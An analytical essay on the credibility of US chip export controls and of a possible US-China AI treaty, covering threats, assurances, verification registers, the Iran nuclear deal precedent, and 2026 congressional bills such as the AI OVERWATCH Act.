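Thomas Schelling explained the logic behind the formula in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A threat to shoot a person who takes another step works only if that person expects to be safe after stopping. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), by Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro, develops the point by arguing that a state's power makes its threats more believable but can make its assurances less so, because a powerful state can come back later with new demands.

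Washington can credibly threaten to stop chip sales because its allies and companies hold so many critical parts of the supply chain. For the same reason, Beijing might fear that a limit on AI training would be followed by demands about rare earths or Taiwan, backed by the same threat. Cebul and colleagues tested their theory with a survey of Americans about an imaginary dispute with China. The survey supports the general mechanism but provides little evidence about how Chinese leaders would judge an American promise.

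Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring is difficult because inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance without learning so much that they threaten the inspected country's security. They found this trade-off in attempts to control Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, in arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War.

The same conflict would arise with MIRI's register. Scher and colleagues want chips in declared facilities partly because concentrated chips are easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable. From Beijing's perspective, the list it used to prove compliance would also identify targets. If the United States left the treaty after a year, China could stop updating the list, but the United States would still know where the data centres were. Doubt about future US policy therefore makes even a neutral register harder for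 China to accept.

Aarne and Petrie hope that hardware can reduce this conflict by proving that a chip followed the rules without showing what it computed. Governments would still have to trust the hardware. If inspectors tested one chip in every thousand, a batch of 1,000 sabotaged chips would have a 37 percent chance of going undetected at that stage, though the scheme includes other checks during production.

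### The Iran nuclear deal

The US exit from the Iran nuclear deal shows what can happen when a country complies with an agreement but loses the promised reward. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored US sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran mostly stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, compared with the agreed limit of 3.67 percent.

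American threats still looked credible after the US left the Iran deal. Many European companies left Iran for fear of US sanctions even though their governments still supported the deal. The American assurance, however, collapsed. In the formula, t may have risen, but a fell so far that a higher t could not make compliance worthwhile.

Monitoring lasted longer than the economic bargain. Iran continued to allow the deal's additional inspections until February 2021, almost three years after the US exit. This fits the idea that a register can keep working for a while after a promise of supply is broken. Scher and colleagues use Iran as a precedent for sanctions and military action. They mention that the UN lifted most of its sanctions after the 2015 deal, but not that the US later left it.

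The comparison with the Iran deal fits badly in several ways. Only Iran accepted nuclear limits, whereas the MIRI draft would also restrict American AI developers, so the United States would regain the freedom to train large models by leaving. Iran could do little economic damage in return, while China could restrict rare earths and has a growing chip industry. That might make Washington more careful about breaking an agreement with China. But the Iran deal never went to the Senate as a treaty, which makes it quite similar to the export rules that BIS can change without Congress.

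### A treaty is not an embargo

None of the reversals since 2022 broke an AI treaty, because none existed. A government may also behave more reliably when it has made a formal commitment and receives something in return. BIS can make rule changes that take effect the day it publishes them. By contrast, the MIRI draft would require a member to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and it would give China a say in how the treaty worked.

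This is a good reason not to treat the H20 ban as proof that the United States would break a treaty, but an assurance depends on more than its legal form. As Scher and colleagues note, the United States withdrew in 2019 from a nuclear missile treaty of unlimited duration. The exit rules they propose are stricter than any precedent they found. A departing member would have to send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the council controlled, or make them permanently unusable. It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing either after deciding to leave.

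Scher and colleagues consider stronger measures, including switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft. Aarne and Petrie explore such measures further, including an arrangement in which chips would need licences that other blocs could refuse to renew. A country behind in AI could then press the leader to slow down or share technology. This mutual veto would let Beijing threaten to withhold computing power, a threat that under today's controls comes almost entirely from Washington.

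If every bloc had to approve the renewal of a chip's licence, any one of them could shut down a violator's chips, but also those of a country that had complied. Requiring only a majority would make compliant countries safer, though a violator with enough allies could keep its chips running. Fixed rules that no government can change alone avoid much of this danger for chips already delivered, but they do not oblige anyone to deliver more.

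### Mutual fear

Both governments might accept a treaty simply because they fear what would happen without one, which is MIRI's main hope. Suppose Beijing therefore values American restraint at 20 and would lose it by cheating. The net loss from its own restraint falls from 30 to 10, so complying becomes better than cheating even when a and t are both 0.6. If Beijing values American restraint at 35, it gains from complying even without any chip supply.

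In that case governments would not need to threaten to withhold chips or promise to supply them, but they would still need a register and control over production to know that the other side was complying. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections can often replace technical checks that are not ready, if governments have enough political will. Aarne and Petrie's verification scheme could also rely on mutual fear, because if one country stopped proving its compliance, the others could stop complying too.

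Neither government shows much sign yet of being that afraid. The 2026 summits produced general statements about human control and a channel for incidents, but no limits on training. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that begins with similar declarations and better communication, and they accept that the political will for the full treaty does not exist. Fear could grow quickly after a serious incident, but if it grew in only one country, that country would still need a way to persuade the other.

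The United States would also be promising to limit its own AI training. If Beijing doubted that Washington would keep supplying chips, it might also doubt that Washington would stop its laboratories from training larger models. Inspectors inside American data centres could ease the doubt about training more directly than the doubt about chip supply, since they could see a banned training run but not a future decision to stop exports.

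### The premise of bipartisan support

Belfield argued that chip controls were durable enough to be the basis for a treaty. He wrote that they had so much support from both US parties that they would "continue for the foreseeable future", and he expected governments to strengthen them step by step. His paper is dated September 2024 and appeared online in July 2025, the month the US government promised to license H20 exports again.

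He was right that the controls would continue. In December 2026 the United States still restricts Nvidia's best chips, HBM and advanced chipmaking tools, and it has added a rule on rented computing. The controls also still have support from both parties in Congress, and the Chip Security Act has sponsors from both.

But that support did not stop the administration from loosening controls on the H20 and H200, suspending the Affiliates Rule or dropping the worldwide licensing system. Congress gave the executive branch wide power over export rules, so a majority that favours strict controls must pass a new law to prevent a reversal. Belfield treated political support as though it determined how officials would use that power.

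Besides keeping the controls in place, governments under his agreement would have to tighten them when a country failed its safety checks and relax them when it passed. No change to the US chip rules since 2022 has followed that pattern.

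## Bills and formulas that would make controls harder to reverse

In early December 2026 Congress was close to writing some chip controls into law. The leading bill would make chip sales to China slower and harder to approve. It would not stop the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from banning more chips overnight, so it would add more credibility to American threats than to American assurances.

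### Why BIS can act within days

Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts export rules from public notice and comment and from the usual delay before a new rule takes effect. It also blocks the usual way of challenging a regulation in court.

The latest extension of the Affiliates Rule's suspension shows how easily the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can keep a control suspended. BIS filed the extension on a Thursday in November 2026, and it took effect the following Monday. BIS classed it as "not significant" and did not have to analyse its effect on small businesses.

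Congress granted this power in the defence act for 2019, and supporters of the new bills want to use another defence act to take some of it back. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to one is much more likely to become law than a separate bill.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April. Brian Mast offered similar text in the House in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Both would write the current performance limits into law for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

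BIS would have to refuse every licence for a data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more, such as Nvidia's B200, and for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more that first went on sale after January 1, 2026. Nvidia therefore could not design a new chip at the H200's level for China.

Sales of the H200 itself could continue, but BIS would have to send each proposed licence to two congressional committees 30 days before approving it (60 days in summer). BIS would also have to name the buyer and certify, among other things, that the sale would not help a foreign military, leave American buyers short of chips or reduce the US lead in installed computing power.

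Mast's version lets Congress block a licence by joint resolution within the review period. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this to the process used for arms sales since 1976. But a president can veto a joint resolution, which weakens this check. In 2019 both chambers voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override him. The Senate version of the chip bill has the waiting period but no blocking clause. Congress could pass a law against a sale even without that clause, so the review mainly adds delay and information.

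The bill would have affected some past changes much more than others:

| Change | Likely effect of the AI OVERWATCH Act |
|---|---|
| H20 ban, April 2025 | None, because the bill does not limit new restrictions |
| AI Diffusion Rule dropped, May 2025 | Licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries stays clearly in force |
| H20 licences, August 2025 | No licence before mid-September, because the H20's memory bandwidth brings it under the bill and summer reviews take 60 days |
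| Affiliates Rule suspended, November 2025 | None |
| H200 moved to case-by-case review, January 2026 | Certifications and a 30-day wait for each licence |

The bill also restricts changes to the thresholds. Commerce would first have to send Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, including a judgement on whether China would cut back its own chip production if it could buy American chips. BIS would then have to wait two years before adjusting the thresholds, and any change would require 30 days' consultation and a majority vote of an interagency committee.

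Yet both texts would begin with a reversal, cancelling every existing licence for these chips on the day of enactment and making BIS refuse new ones until two weeks after it had submitted the strategy. A Chinese company still waiting for H200s that BIS had approved would lose its permission even if it had broken no conditions. Senator Jim Banks, the lead sponsor, did not mention the cancellation when he listed the key provisions of the version in the Senate defence bill, so negotiators may have dropped it.

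### Support, opposition and the vote in December

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* lists among the bill's supporters American Compass, a conservative think tank, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy. FDD Action argues that American companies should not have to wait behind Chinese ones for scarce chips.

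Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to a September report (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argues for leaving the provisions out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American chip industry. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

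The scandal over Nvidia's Chinese sales weakened the opposition. On December 3 Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had reinstated as chief executive in November, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Shortly before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three bills to the defence package: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act on tracking chips, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bills needed no other lawmaker's approval to be included.

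Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group for secure AI, saw up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told the same outlet that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him.

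The resulting ban may be less permanent than its supporters suggest. The version in the package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips such as the B200 for at least 18 months. If it became law in December 2026, the ban could lapse in June 2028, while Trump is still president. A president could also decline to enforce it. In 2025 Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's US business.

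### Priority for US buyers and control of rentals

The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China. It passed the Senate in 2025, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), but Congress dropped it from that year's final defence act. Banks, who also sponsored this bill, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it. The White House had backed Nvidia.

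Parts of the bill survived in the H200 rule of January 2026, which forbids exports that would delay American orders. BIS can delete those conditions as quickly as it wrote them. If Congress made them law, they would prevent officials from loosening controls during a chip shortage, but not when chips are plentiful. They would also make China's chip supply depend on American demand, which Chinese companies can't influence by behaving well.

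The Remote Access Security Act would state that export control law covers cloud computing. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that the House had passed it by February 2026. The act could cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, which the remote-access rule of November 2026 does not reach because it restricts the chips that go into foreign data centres. The act would also stop a later administration from reviving BIS's 2009 opinion that rentals fall outside export law.

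But the act would only authorize BIS to restrict rentals, and officials could still decide not to. The House Select Committee on China supports the act as a clarification of existing law. Tang and Tran describe a privacy drawback. Some experts they consulted thought that if a developer could split a job across ten clusters, regulators might need a threshold ten times lower, and cloud companies would then have to monitor many more lawful customers.

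### Limits set by formula

A formula could reduce officials' discretion without keeping the same threshold for years. Triolo argues that fixed thresholds go out of date quickly. The October 2022 rule treated 14- and 16-nanometre chips as advanced when leading manufacturers were already making chips at 5 and 7 nanometres. He favours regular updates with advice from a standing technical body.

One version of the sliding scale would set the US limit each year at

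limit = m × TPP of Huawei's flagship AI chip

where m is a multiplier that Congress chooses. The Ascend 910C, at 0.76 of an H100, had a TPP of about 12,000 in 2025. The Ascend 950, the flagship for 2026, has about 8,000. The other obvious benchmark is the American frontier. For that, the table below uses the B200's TPP of 36,000 for 2025 and about 62,000 for 2026, the average that Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's output implies.

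| Formula | Limit in 2025 | Limit in 2026 | H200 (TPP 15,832) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to Huawei's flagship (m = 1) | 12,000 | 8,000 | Refused in both years |
| 1.5 times Huawei's flagship (m = 1.5) | 18,000 | 12,000 | Allowed in 2025, refused in 2026 |
| One third of the Nvidia benchmark | 12,000 | About 20,600 | Refused in 2025, allowed in 2026 |

All three formulas would have allowed the H20 in both years and refused the B200. If BIS had been bound by any of them, it could not have banned the H20 in April 2025. Washington refused the H200 in one year and allowed it in the other, and the second formula would have required the opposite decision each time.

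The results depend heavily on details that lobbyists would fight over. A limit on memory bandwidth equal to that of Huawei's best chip would have blocked the H20 in 2025, because the 910C has only about 3.2 terabytes a second and the H20 has 4.0. The same limit would have allowed the H20 once the best version of Huawei's 950 matched its bandwidth. The limit based on Huawei's flagship is higher in 2025 partly because TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, so the formula would have rewarded Huawei for evading a US ban. It would also reward Beijing for supporting its own chipmakers, a problem Rhodium Group warned of with sliding scales in general.

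Tying the limit to American chips avoids both problems, because nothing Huawei does can raise it. Chinese buyers would stay a constant distance behind, which suits a policy of preserving a lead. But China could buy more powerful chips every year, so this limit would fit less well with a treaty that sets a fixed ceiling on training.

The H200 rule already limits quantity by a formula, capping exports at half of US sales. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that this would allow just under one million H200s. American data centres are now retiring the chip, so the allowance will hardly grow. This kind of formula closes a market gradually, without setting a deadline that buyers would rush to beat.

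Fixed review dates would make changes predictable too, but buyers would stock up before any review that might cut them off. Limiting the size of each change would help. If BIS had been allowed to raise the November 2023 TPP limit of 4,800 by at most 20 percent a year, admitting the H200 would have taken seven annual increases, the last in 2030.

### Controls that allies share

The United States could also make its controls harder to reverse by sharing the decision with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which supply essential tools, memory and chips. If each had its own licence requirement, the United States could not reopen sales alone. The United States and its allies applied this principle during the Cold War through a committee called CoCom, in which any member could block an exception for a sale to the Soviet bloc.

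The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking tools with American ones. It would restrict sales and servicing by ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Negotiators softened the bill by replacing a complete ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement to get US permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, which is one reason the Dutch might resist.

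The legal basis for allied controls matters more than whether the allies align with Washington. If Dutch companies comply only because American law applies to them, Washington can lift the restrictions at any time, so the arrangement does nothing to prevent a reversal. A Dutch law would stay in force after an American one lapsed. But shared control makes it harder to reward China. If five governments had to agree, and each was independently 70 percent likely to approve relief that China had earned, China would have only a 17 percent chance of getting it. The governments would therefore need to agree on the conditions for relief in advance.

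### Relief that follows from conduct

At the December hearing, Scott said the door to chip sales to China must be locked and the key "must be thrown away" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A ban that nobody can lift is a firm threat to a country that still has access to lose, but it gives a country already under the ban no reason to behave better. If officials can lift the ban whenever they like, the incentive also fails, because China may hope to get the chips without changing its conduct or fear losing them even if it does.

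Conditional controls try to avoid both failures by setting in law what China must do and what it then receives. The AI OVERWATCH Act applies this idea to American companies. A company that met published standards on security, ownership and customer checks, and passed yearly audits, could ship chips to its own data centres in many countries without a licence. The bill's conditions for sales to China don't address how safely the buyer develops AI.

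An older law shows why relief should be automatic. In 1974 Congress made normal trade with the Soviet Union and other communist countries depend on whether they let their citizens emigrate. President Clinton found in 1994 that Russia fully complied, but Congress did not permanently lift the condition for Russia until 2012, when it added new sanctions over human rights. Russia had normal trade terms during those 18 years, but no lasting assurance that they would continue.

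A chip law could instead order BIS to license, say, 100,000 H200-class chips for every quarter in which inspectors confirmed that China had kept to an agreed training limit. A violation would stop the next delivery without a decision by the president. China would keep the chips already delivered, so small instalments would limit what it could gain by complying for a while and then cheating.

Such a law would shift much of the responsibility from politicians to inspectors. If they wrongly reported a violation 5 percent of the time, China would face a 34 percent chance of at least one undeserved cut-off in two years. Requiring two independent teams to agree would reduce that chance to 2 percent. But if each team caught 80 percent of real violations, both would catch only 64 percent. Negotiators would have to decide whether false reports or missed violations worried them more, and China and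 the United States would probably disagree.
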